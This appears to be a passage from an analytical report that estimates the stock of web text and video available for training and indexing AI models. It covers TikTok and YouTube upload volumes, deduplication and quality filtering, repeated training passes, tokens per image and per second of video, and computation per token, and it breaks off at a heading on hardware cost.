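TikTok's video addresses are easier to guess than YouTube's because they contain the time of posting. Each address includes a 19-digit number, which is 64 digits long in binary. The first 32 binary digits record the second the user posted the video, and some of the rest hardly vary. A researcher can choose a second and try the possible endings to find videos posted then.

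Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) collected more than 99 per cent of the TikTok posts from one full hour, and from a single minute in each hour of a day in April 2024. They scaled up the minutes to estimate the total for the whole day, which was 117 million posts in the first version of their paper. The journal version, *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026), gives 269 million, a large revision for a method meant to capture nearly every post.

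Even so, TikTok's 269 million posts a day are about 13 times YouTube's number of uploads. TikTok posts are short, but they would have to average less than ten seconds for TikTok to receive less footage than YouTube, which takes in 500 hours a minute. If the average post lasts 20 seconds, TikTok takes in about 1,040 hours a minute, twice as much as YouTube, or 62,000 years of footage a year. With the earlier estimate of 117 million posts a day and the same average length, TikTok would take in about 450 hours a minute, slightly less than YouTube.

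A more recent figure can be derived from TikTok's enforcement report, which IT-Online says counted 184 million videos removed in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5 per cent of all uploads. That implies about 37 billion uploads in the quarter, or 410 million a day. Since the 0.5 is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 370 to 450 million a day. Compared with 269 million in April 2024, this would be growth of 19 to 33 per cent a year. However, the two figures come from different methods, and the two versions of the 2024 estimate differ by more than this growth. The figures also count posts without measuring their length.

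Public data for Instagram, Facebook and the other big video platforms is scarcer. Zheng and colleagues quote a 2025 survey of recommendation systems in which the researchers said they knew of no published random samples from platforms other than YouTube. If TikTok adds twice as many hours as YouTube, an estimate of all online video based on YouTube misses at least two thirds of the hours added each year. This gap matters for claims about all online video, but not for a developer who wants to index one platform.

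TikTok's stock of video is also probably growing faster than YouTube's in percentage terms, because TikTok has far fewer years of accumulated footage. No one has published a total running time for TikTok that would allow the calculation made above for YouTube.

### What the world's cameras could record

Villalobos and colleagues also asked how much video people could make if they recorded everything. In 2020, manufacturers produced about 7 billion image sensors, the chips that turn light into pictures in phones, cars and security cameras. If all of them recorded continuously for a year (about 31.6 million seconds), they would produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video.

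The researchers describe this as 1,000 times the stock of video on the web, but their own numbers give a much larger ratio. Ten years of YouTube uploads at 1 trillion seconds a year is 10¹³ seconds, and 2 × 10¹⁷ is 20,000 times that. Against Omdia's 8.8 trillion seconds, the ratio is about 23,000.

This upper bound is flawed because it counts only the sensors made in one year. Cameras last for several years, so more are in use at any time. The bound is still very loose, because almost none of this footage exists. A phone has several sensors, and its owner uses each for a few minutes a day at most. Many sensors in cars and factories send their images to a computer that acts on them without saving them, and security systems usually record over old footage after some days or weeks.

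Storage would be a problem too. At one megabit per second, which is low quality for video, 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds would take up 25 billion terabytes. That is about three quarters of the 33 billion terabytes per year that Villalobos and colleagues cite for all kinds of data.

Most of the video people record stays private. A shop's security video or a family's phone clips reach a public platform only if someone uploads them, and so far people have uploaded a tiny fraction. A developer who wants to train on public video can therefore leave footage that hasn't been uploaded out of estimates of the available video. A company that runs its own cameras already holds the footage it may want to index, just as a mail provider holds its customers' messages. The company's indexing workload depends on how many cameras it has and how long it keeps the footage, and it can grow far faster than the amount of video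 on YouTube.

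## How much of the content is worth using

A developer who tries to train on "all available content" ends up with far less than the roughly 500 trillion tokens of indexed text, or the 280,000 years of video on YouTube. Many pages are copies of other pages, many more are spam or boilerplate, and some are off limits. Developers usually remove duplicates, filter for quality, and then check what they may use. The content that remains is the usable share, and they then decide how many training passes to make over it. Extra passes add no content, but they let the model learn more from each token.

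An indexing team also gains from removing duplicates, but it has much less reason to filter for quality, since somebody may want to find a badly written page.

### Removing duplicates

Crawlers visit the same addresses month after month, so an archive of the web holds many identical pages. To remove them, a program turns each page's text into a short fingerprint and keeps one page per fingerprint. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this step for Beam, a language model the company released in November 2026. Exact matching reduced 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers to 97 billion.

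Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. Two shops may publish the same product description with a different name at the top, and their fingerprints won't match. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) used MinHash, which splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens, applies thousands of scrambling functions to the runs, and keeps the smallest result from each function. The probability that two documents agree on each result equals the share of their combined runs that both contain, so the number of matches estimates how similar they are. They also cut any passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere.

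These steps removed about half of the text that had passed the quality filters. Reflection AI's near-duplicate removal also cut its text roughly in half, from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion.

To test whether the cleaning helped, Penedo and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 27 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on six tasks was 52.7 per cent with raw text, 54.3 per cent after quality filtering and 56.2 per cent after filtering and deduplication. When they applied the two steps separately to four older datasets, deduplication improved the results on all four, but filtering worsened them on one. Every model in a comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment shows that cleaned text is on average more useful per token than raw text, but not that the discarded text was worthless.

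Deduplication reduces the computation needed for indexing with almost no downside, because the team runs its model on one copy of a text and attaches the result to every address where that text appears.

### Filtering text for quality

RefinedWeb's pipeline kept 48 per cent of Common Crawl's documents after the language check, 23 per cent after the quality rules and a little over 10 per cent after deduplication. The quality rules use simple checks to drop documents with too many repeated lines, odd lengths or too many symbols for the number of words, and they delete lines such as navigation buttons. More than half of the loss happened at the language check, mostly because the pages were not in English, and a developer building a multilingual model would keep many of those pages. The results therefore don't show that nearly 90 per cent of the web is unusable, though Penedo and colleagues often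 get credit for showing this.

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much more text a developer could cut after applying such rules. They started with 7.6 billion tokens from one Common Crawl snapshot and used a larger model to measure each passage's perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts the text. They then kept 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the text, choosing the most predictable, the middle or the least predictable passages, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection.

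Training on the middle 50 per cent gave the best result, improving the new model's perplexity on unseen text by 0.97 per cent compared with using everything. The middle 30 per cent gave a 0.80 per cent gain. The most predictable passages made the worst training data. Every small model processed 33 billion tokens, so the model that trained on half the data saw each passage almost nine times. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of repetition.

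Marion and colleagues found that half of an already filtered sample of Common Crawl was enough, which does not show how much of the raw crawl is worth using. Their study is the source of a widely repeated claim that the best result uses about 10 per cent of raw Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues reasoned that ordinary filters had cut the snapshot to 20 per cent of its original size and that pruning then halved it. But the 20 per cent was a random sample, which Marion and colleagues took because training on more would have cost too much.

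More recent work has moved away from looking for a single best percentage. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to questions from standard tests, then varied how many they kept. Small training runs did best with a narrow selection, the top 3 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP. The best share rose with computation, and the researchers project that it will reach 30 per cent at 10²³ FLOP. The source pools had already been lightly filtered. One held 24 trillion tokens, so 30 per cent of it would be about 7 trillion.

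In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with enough computation should filter training data at all. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of the sample. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it took to find the best result.

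Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. A 15-million-parameter model did worse with the unfiltered sample than with most of the filtered versions and showed no sign of catching up. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. Their explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to learn the junk separately, while in a small model the junk takes up capacity needed for everything else.

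Unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text only with enough training compute, and the amount needed rises with the size of the dataset. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to reach that point, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over a 10-billion-token one. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full 240 trillion tokens would require about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the largest pre-training runs they cite, and five times what Epoch AI considered likely to be feasible by 2030. The largest sample tested was only 1/24,000 the size of the full archive, so the 10³⁰ figure could be well off. For the next few years, anyone training on the whole web has good reason to filter it.

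Reflection AI's pipeline shows what one developer kept in late 2026. The figures cover general English pages and pages on mathematics, code and science.

| Stage | Trillion tokens left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| After exact matching | 111.0 | |
| After removing near-duplicates | 52.7 | 47% |
| After rules | 19.5 | 37% |
| After trained quality classifiers | 9.7 | 50% |

The averages cover subjects with very different results. About 7 per cent of the general English text survived all three cuts, compared with about a third of the scientific and mathematical text. Reflection AI used separate rules for technical pages because the standard ones would have thrown out 80 to 88 per cent of the technical text it ended up using. Rules that penalise symbols and unusual line lengths are bound to reject some useful equations and program code.

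Test results for its classifier filter for general English text also fit the idea that the best share of data to keep grows with scale. Keeping the top three of twenty quality tiers worked best in small tests, and keeping the top six worked best in the largest. The engineers kept the top nine because the real training run would be much bigger than any of the tests.

### The 10 to 40 per cent estimate

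Villalobos and colleagues estimate, with 95 per cent confidence, that 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is usable. They based the range on RefinedWeb and the pruning study, and the lower end is partly the result of misreading the pruning study. The range still looks sensible, since Reflection AI kept 9.7 trillion of 52.7 trillion deduplicated tokens, or 18 per cent, which is close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

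The range of 10 to 40 per cent applies to deduplicated text, but the estimate of 510 trillion tokens covers all indexed pages, including copies. Applying the range directly to that estimate gives 51 to 204 trillion usable tokens. If half of the text were near-duplicates, as in the two pipelines above, the usable stock would be only 26 to 102 trillion. Google's index probably needs a smaller correction, because Google tries to list one version of each duplicated page.

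Public datasets are smaller than either range. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and its 1.3-trillion-token educational subset. Both focus on English.

### Choosing among videos

No estimate of the usable share of video has been tested equally well. A commonly cited Omdia statistic, reported by Advanced Television, is that 1 per cent of YouTube's videos account for 91 per cent of viewing time. That 1 per cent is 290 million videos. If they averaged 15 minutes each, they would add up to about 8,300 years, or 3 per cent of YouTube's footage.

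There isn't much reason to think those are also the best 3 per cent for training. Music videos make up a third of all viewing time, but a song played a billion times provides only one song's worth of training data. Views measure how many people enjoy something, while a developer wants material that teaches the model something it hasn't already learned. Marion and colleagues found that the most predictable text is the least useful, which suggests that a polished video much like thousands of others may be less useful than an obscure recording of someone repairing a pump.

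None of the text pipelines above selects pages by popularity. Reflection AI comes closest, using popularity to choose which copy of a duplicated code file to keep. Popularity is a poor way to rank videos, but view counts could help remove the worst uploads, such as accidental recordings, since a video that people watch to the end is at least watchable.

The case against selecting videos by popularity is stronger for a search index. People can already find the famous videos, so an index is most useful for something like a council meeting or a lecture with forty views, which nobody would find from its title. Viewing figures also depend partly on what the current search engine can find, so a better index could change them. They are more useful for deciding what to transcribe first. A team could transcribe the popular 3 per cent with an expensive model, then run a cheaper one over the rest.

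### Access

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file of instructions that crawlers follow voluntarily. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on C4, an older dataset made from Common Crawl. In a single year, new restrictions closed off about 5 per cent of its tokens, but more than 28 per cent of the tokens from its most actively maintained sites, whose pages a quality filter would keep. Sites that supplied 45 per cent of the tokens restricted crawling in their terms of service.

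Blocks on crawlers also mostly affect new content, because a developer who saved a site's pages before the block still has the old text. Newcomers without saved copies can use Common Crawl's older captures.

Copyright law limits what developers may do with the copies they hold. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle the case, or about 3,000 dollars a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Other courts don't have to follow either ruling. European Union law allows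 commercial text mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out. For web pages, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

Under these rulings, how a developer obtained a work matters as well as what the developer did with it. Some developers leave out legally doubtful material as a precaution. Reflection AI, for instance, dropped code files with restrictive licences.

Platforms use contracts as well as technical barriers to restrict automated access. YouTube blocks automated queries, and its terms forbid automated access without permission, except by public search engines. Omdia describes YouTube's videos as the backbone of the video data Google uses to train its Gemini models. The usable share of YouTube could therefore be large for Google and close to zero for a competitor without a licence, even though both can watch every public video.

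Villalobos and colleagues also object to using private messages and closed social networks because training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy and social media posts are probably lower in quality than web pages.

### Repeating the data

A developer who has collected all the good text can train on it again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters for up to 1,500 passes. In their clearest comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size that made one pass over 178 billion.

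They fitted a formula for the effective dataset size D′, the amount of fresh text that would teach a model as much as the repeated text does:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values for each unique token:

| Passes | Effective size, as a multiple of U | Value of the last pass relative to fresh text |
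|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

Villalobos and colleagues took a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times from this work, then lowered the top of the range to 5 because larger gains require too much computation. By the formula, a fivefold gain takes between five and six passes, but a fifteenfold gain takes about 42, nearly three times as many passes as the gain itself. Published models usually make between one and four passes.

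The cap has held up well. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on Common Crawl text, with and without repetition. They then looked up how much fresh text a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss. For example, if two passes over a billion tokens match one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

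A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text, which agrees with the older formula. After that, the value fell much faster than the formula predicts. Repeated tokens dropped to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about five passes when the model had 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300. The older formula predicts about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong's numbers imply an effective gain of about three after five passes and five and a half after ten, so a gain of five is possible only for a model with many training tokens for its size.

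Chai and Xiong also found that repetition can do harm, which the older formula rules out. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. Larger models trained on a fixed collection overfitted sooner, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for a developer who has run out of text and hopes to keep making models bigger. Working through one part of the data several times before moving on was also worse than spreading the repeats out.

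Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens gain value as the number of tokens per parameter grows, while Qin and colleagues found that they lose value. Chai and Xiong think the results differ because Qin and colleagues inferred the value from a fitted formula, where small errors in the fit become large errors in the result. Taking the value from measured training runs seems safer, though none of these models is close to commercial size.

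In practice, developers repeat some kinds of data more than others. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, 13.7 trillion of them unique, for an average of 1.7 passes. Code averaged 2.3 passes, scientific text 2.1 and English web pages 1.5, with the best pages repeated most. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when data is limited, mixing in program code could also double the effective amount, even for tasks in ordinary language.

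Putting the steps together gives the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues use in their forecast. The middle of 10 to 40 per cent is 20 per cent on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of a threefold to fivefold gain is about 3.9:

$$510 \text{ trillion} \times 0.2 \times 3.9 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The 400 trillion is a measure of learning value. Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct.

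### Machine-made content

Some of the new text and video comes from AI systems. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That equals 9 to 25 per cent of the text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate people uploaded that year. Most of this output was probably answers that users read once and never published.

Estimates of how much published content is machine-written depend on detection software. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and reported in 2025 that about half of the articles published since late 2024 were mainly machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and articles are only one kind of page, so this result doesn't show that half of all new text is machine-written. Omdia lists AI-generated content among the causes of YouTube's growth but doesn't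 give its share.

People fear that training on AI-generated material will cause model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2023 after training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Every model slightly under-represents rare things, the next one copies that distortion and adds its own, and after several generations the output becomes uniform and unrealistic.

The main reply is that nobody has to throw away the human text. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose a researcher estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 measurements, generates 1,000 artificial heights around that estimate, and makes a new estimate from those alone. Each round adds a fresh dose of random error, so after ten rounds the variance of the estimate is ten times what it was at the start. If the researcher instead adds each batch to all the earlier data, the new batch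 has less influence every time, and the variance after n rounds is the original multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^{2}}$$

The sum never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for linear regression and saw the same levelling-off in experiments with small language models.

The web resembles the second case more than the first, because new pages join an archive that still holds the old ones. However, the calculation covers only random error. If models share a systematic fault, such as repeating the same false claim, adding more of their output strengthens it. Mohri and colleagues used an archive from before 2023, which contains little machine-made text, and they consider it unclear whether the growing share of such text will do damage. Their work suggests that confident falsehoods are a bigger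 danger than gibberish, since a large model can learn to ignore gibberish.

Quality filters may not help much with machine-made text, because they look for fluent, well-organised writing, which language models produce easily. Developers can check machine-made text more reliably in mathematics and programming, where a computer can test the answer, and training on it has worked well there. An indexing team has a simpler problem, since every machine-made page it indexes adds to its costs just as any other page does.

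## Converting text and video into tokens and computation

Estimating the computation needed to process content requires the number of tokens in a page, an image or a second of video, and the FLOP a model needs for each token. Both figures are fairly settled for text. Published figures for the number of tokens in a second of video differ by a factor of more than 300, partly because some measure the work of processing that second and others its value for training.

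### Text and images

A tokenizer is software that splits text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers usually build this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until it reaches the size they want. *MoMa* (2024) gives a vocabulary size of 65,536 for Chameleon, a Meta model that reads and produces both text and images.

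Google's *Understand and count tokens* also gives an average of four characters per token for Gemini models, but the average varies with the material. Villalobos and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer averaged 4.4 characters per token on web pages, 3.8 on program code and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry. The four-character rule can therefore be wrong by about a factor of two for a particular collection.

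To convert an image into tokens, designers divide it into a grid of square patches. One common method uses an encoder network to turn each patch into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the closest entry in a learned table called the codebook. That entry's position in the table is the token. Chameleon turns an image of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, one for every 16 × 16 pixels, using a codebook of 8,192 entries. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of tokens.

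Yu, Weber and colleagues (2024) dropped the grid of tokens in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation*. Their encoder reads all the patches along with 32 extra tokens that aren't tied to any place in the image, then keeps only those 32. Neighbouring patches are often alike, and the extra tokens can summarise them together. The method rebuilt images of 256 × 256 pixels reasonably well from 32 tokens, where earlier methods used 256 or 1,024. More tokens improved the result, but not by much beyond 128.

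A model that only reads images doesn't need to reconstruct them, so it can take the encoder's output directly, without a codebook. Yu and colleagues mention systems that compress an image to 64 tokens this way. Commercial models can use many more. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use up to 1,120 tokens for a still image by default, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest.

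### Sound and video

Google's documentation gives two rates for sound, 25 and 32 tokens per second. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to at most 4 or 5 tokens per second. A transcript of a video therefore uses far fewer tokens than its soundtrack, but it leaves out music, tone of voice and background noise.

For video, the rate is

$$\text{tokens per second} = \text{frames per second} \times \text{tokens per frame} + \text{sound tokens per second}$$

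Gemini models sample video at one frame per second by default. Google's *Video understanding* lists 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 at high resolution, plus 32 tokens per second for sound. The totals are 98 and 290 tokens per second, which Google rounds to 100 and 300 after adding timestamps. The newer table in Google's media resolution guide lists 70 and 280 tokens per frame and 25 per second for sound, which gives nearly the same totals. Low resolution is the default, and Google recommends high resolution only when a model must read dense text or small details.

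A typical video has 24 to 60 frames per second, so sampling one per second discards over 95 per cent of them. Google warns that the model may miss fast action. A developer can also set the frame rate. Each second of video takes about 65 tokens at half a frame per second and low resolution, and would take almost 7,800 at high resolution if all 30 frames of ordinary footage were used.

Google has already changed its default video setting once. The blog post *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes earlier documentation in which the standard was 258 tokens per frame and a model with a million-token limit could take in slightly less than an hour of video. The same model can now take in nearly three hours at the default setting. The change cut the work per second of video by two thirds without any improvement in hardware.

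With other companies' models, the developer may have to choose the frame rate. *Video understanding*, documentation from APIYI, which resells access to models, lists GPT and Grok models as accepting only images, so the developer has to extract frames and send them separately. APIYI also sent Gemini a ten-second test clip and was charged 660 video tokens, or 66 per second. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI charged 255 tokens for a 512 × 512 image in June 2024, so sending one frame per second would have used about as many tokens as Gemini's high setting.

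Some newer Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model consults the transcript and loads only the frames it needs to answer a question. In Google's example, a one-hour lecture takes 1.08 million tokens normally and about 108,000 in agentic mode, or 30 per second. The larger number assumes high resolution, and at the default setting the lecture would take 360,000 tokens, which reduces the saving from 90 per cent to 70. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* adds that, in Google's own tests, the benchmark with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy. The mode is less useful for indexing, because the frames skipped for one question may contain what someone later searches for.

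### What an image is worth as training data

Text-token equivalents measure the training value of data rather than the computation needed to process it. The lowest estimates rest on *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a study of how models improve with size on text, images, video and mathematics. According to Epoch AI, the study found that an image of 32 × 32 pixels adds about as much information to a description as two or three words, or 2 to 4 tokens. Ordinary pictures are larger, so this is a lower bound for them.

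The same study estimated that specifying such an image exactly, pixel by pixel, takes about 6,800 nats of information. That is nearly 10,000 bits, roughly what 600 text tokens can store at 16 bits each. Most of it is fine detail unrelated to what the picture shows. A model that generates pictures needs to learn far more of this detail than one that labels them.

File size and pixel count are poor measures of the value of data. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, a survey of more than 200 models, notes that a 4K image has many times the pixels of an HD image but probably not many times the information.

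Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 30 tokens per image, the geometric mean of about 3 and the hundreds that image encoders often use. Epoch AI later started from the 32-token encoder. A token chosen from a codebook of 2¹¹ entries holds 11 bits, while a token from a typical text vocabulary of 2¹⁶ entries holds 16, so 32 image tokens correspond to 32 × 11 ÷ 16 = 22 text tokens. The same rule converts Chameleon's 1,024 image tokens to 832 text tokens. Epoch described its full range of 2 to 290 tokens per image as an extremely rough guess.

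Both teams also assumed that a second of video is worth as much as an independent image, which is probably an overestimate. In Epoch's own comparison of file sizes, a high-resolution image takes 2 megabytes and a second of video about 0.2, which would make the second worth 2 or 3 tokens instead of 22. But video compression discards detail that viewers won't notice, so this comparison is weak evidence too.

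The number of tokens a model processes determines how much computation training takes, while their text-token equivalent estimates the benefit. The two can differ widely. *MoMa* puts Chameleon's training data at about 10 trillion tokens of text and images, and Epoch AI puts the image share at 37 per cent. If that is a share of tokens, Chameleon processed 3.7 trillion image tokens, or 3.6 billion images at 1,024 tokens each. At 22 text tokens per image, those images were equivalent to 80 billion text tokens, about 2 per cent of the image tokens processed.

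Epoch expects the gap to close as encoders improve, until token counts are roughly proportional to the information in the content. Google's lower default for video fits this, but its default of 1,120 tokens for a still image is no lower than Chameleon's.

### YouTube in tokens

The rates give very different totals for YouTube's 280,000 years of footage, which is about 8.8 trillion seconds.

| Tokens per second | Basis for the rate | What it estimates | Trillion tokens for YouTube |
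|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Information in a tiny image | Value | 27 |
| 22 | Epoch AI's central guess | Value | 190 |
| 30 | Villalobos and colleagues' guess | Value | 265 |
| 32 | Yu and colleagues' encoder, one small frame per second | Processing | 280 |
| 100 | Gemini, default | Processing | 880 |
| 300 | Gemini, high resolution | Processing | 2,650 |
| 1,024 | Chameleon's encoder, one frame per second | Processing | 9,000 |

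Switching from Gemini's default resolution to high resolution triples the work. If YouTube's stock grows by 7 to 11 per cent a year, as estimated earlier, new uploads would take 11 to 16 years to triple it. An indexing team's choice of settings therefore affects the work much more than whether it starts this year or in three years.

A team can also mix settings. If a tenth of the footage needed high resolution for slides or small print, the average would rise only to about 120 tokens per second. Processing just the soundtrack would take 25 to 32 tokens per second, about a quarter to a third of the default.

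### A slip in the estimate for all video

Villalobos and colleagues give 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents as the total for all the video on the web. Their appendix starts with YouTube, where users upload about 1 trillion seconds of video a year. They multiply by 30 tokens per second and by ten years, and arrive at 100 trillion. The correct product is

$$10^{12} \times 30 \times 10 = 3 \times 10^{14}$$

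or 300 trillion. They probably used 10 tokens per second in the calculation and 30 in the text. At 500 hours a minute the exact upload figure is 946 billion seconds a year, and ten years of that at 10 tokens per second gives 94.6 trillion. They then divide by 7 per cent, YouTube's share of internet traffic, to cover every other site. Dividing 94.6 trillion by 0.07 gives 1,350 trillion, exactly the published total.

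At 30 tokens per second, the total would be about 4,050 trillion tokens, eight times their estimate for indexed text instead of under three times. This weakens their argument less than one might expect, because they estimate that training datasets have grown 2.4-fold a year, and at that pace a stock three times as large would last only about 15 months longer.

Dividing by traffic share is a bigger problem, because it assumes that the other 93 per cent of traffic goes to sites with as much video per visit as YouTube. Much of it goes to search engines, shops and news sites. Epoch AI, where Villalobos worked, used the same 7 per cent to conclude the opposite, that all the video online is probably not much more than YouTube's because YouTube already has such a large share. Epoch estimated the total online at 10 trillion seconds. Neither inference is reliable, given that TikTok alone may now receive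 more footage than YouTube.

If all other platforms together hold twice as much footage as YouTube, the total at 30 tokens per second would be about 800 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the published 1,350 trillion. The multiplication error made the estimate too low, and the traffic adjustment probably made it too high.

Their estimate of 300 trillion tokens for images corresponds to a trillion photos a year for ten years at 30 tokens each. It counts photos people take, most of which they never publish, so the public stock is likely to be smaller.

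### Is video a nearly unlimited source?

A commenter under *Trends in training dataset sizes* wrote that vision data was nearly unlimited, while good human text was finite and probably past its peak. Another commenter cited a rough forum calculation suggesting that video is more limited than that. The calculation assumed that only 1 per cent of video was useful. The second commenter thought this far too low, but raising the share to 100 per cent didn't change the conclusion much.

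The numbers above support the second commenter on published video. At 22 tokens per second, YouTube is equivalent to 190 trillion text tokens, less than half the indexed web before any filtering. At 290 per second, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be equivalent to about 2,600 trillion. Text and video together would then be six times as large as text alone, enough for about two more years of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

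Video could also yield far fewer useful tokens. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that nearly all the useful information in video may be in the spoken words. In that case YouTube would yield at most 44 trillion tokens, even if someone were talking in every second of it, and some of those words already exist as text elsewhere. Epoch AI cites evidence that training on speech and text together can work better than training on either alone, but found too little research to say whether video would make a model better at language.

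The argument that video could supply unlimited training data relies on footage that people could record. The image sensors made in 2020 could in principle capture 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video a year, which at 22 tokens per second would yield more than 8,000 times as many tokens as the indexed web. But a camera pointed at a car park doesn't produce an independent image every second, so 22 tokens per second would be too high a rate for such footage. Developers who want robots to learn from video have more reason to pay for new recordings, because text is a poor substitute for video in that work. For language models, video seems to be a useful but limited addition.

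### Computation per token

Reading a token takes two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A model's computation consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total.

The backward pass in training takes twice as much work because the chip does two such calculations at each layer, one to find how the parameters should change and another to pass the error back to the layer before. With the forward pass, that makes six FLOP per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* writes this as

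$$C = 6NE$$

where C is the total computation, N is the number of parameters (leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers) and E is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats.

The formula is an approximation that omits most of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. That work grows with the length of the input, and video inputs are long. An hour of video at Gemini's default settings is 360,000 tokens, as many as about 200 average web pages. To save computation, the researchers behind the formula limited their own video models to comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. An indexing team can also save computation by cutting a long video into short pieces, but the model then can't connect one piece with another.

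The formula also omits the image encoder's computation, which is relatively small when the main model is large. Yu and colleagues' largest encoder has about 300 million parameters and processes 256 patches and 32 extra tokens, so it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per image. A main model with 41 billion parameters needs 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP to process the encoder's 32 output tokens, about 15 times as much.

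Mixture-of-experts models complicate the choice of N. They split parts of the network into many blocks, or "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Willison (2026) describes Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, as having 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. Reading a token therefore takes about 8.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, 1/24 of the 2 × 10¹² it would take if every parameter were active. An hour of video at 100 tokens per second takes 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

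The developers trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. With the active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With all 975 billion parameters, it would give 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimating training computation therefore requires the active parameter count, which companies don't always disclose. The chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory, so the saving in money can be smaller than the saving in FLOP.

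It is less clear whether the amount of data a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on its total or its active parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter for ordinary models. Inkling had 46 tokens per total parameter and about 1,100 per active parameter. If total parameters determine the need, Epoch AI estimates that a mixture-of-experts developer would run out of data at a FLOP budget at least ten times smaller than a developer of an ordinary model would. Epoch left this out of its forecast because researchers poorly understand how such models scale.

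## How fast hardware improves per dollar

The cost of a computation is its FLOP count divided by p, the amount of computation a dollar buys. The best recent measurement of how fast p grows is Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Memory improves more slowly, while the price of having an AI model do a given task has fallen many times faster.

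### Epoch AI's 2026 measurement

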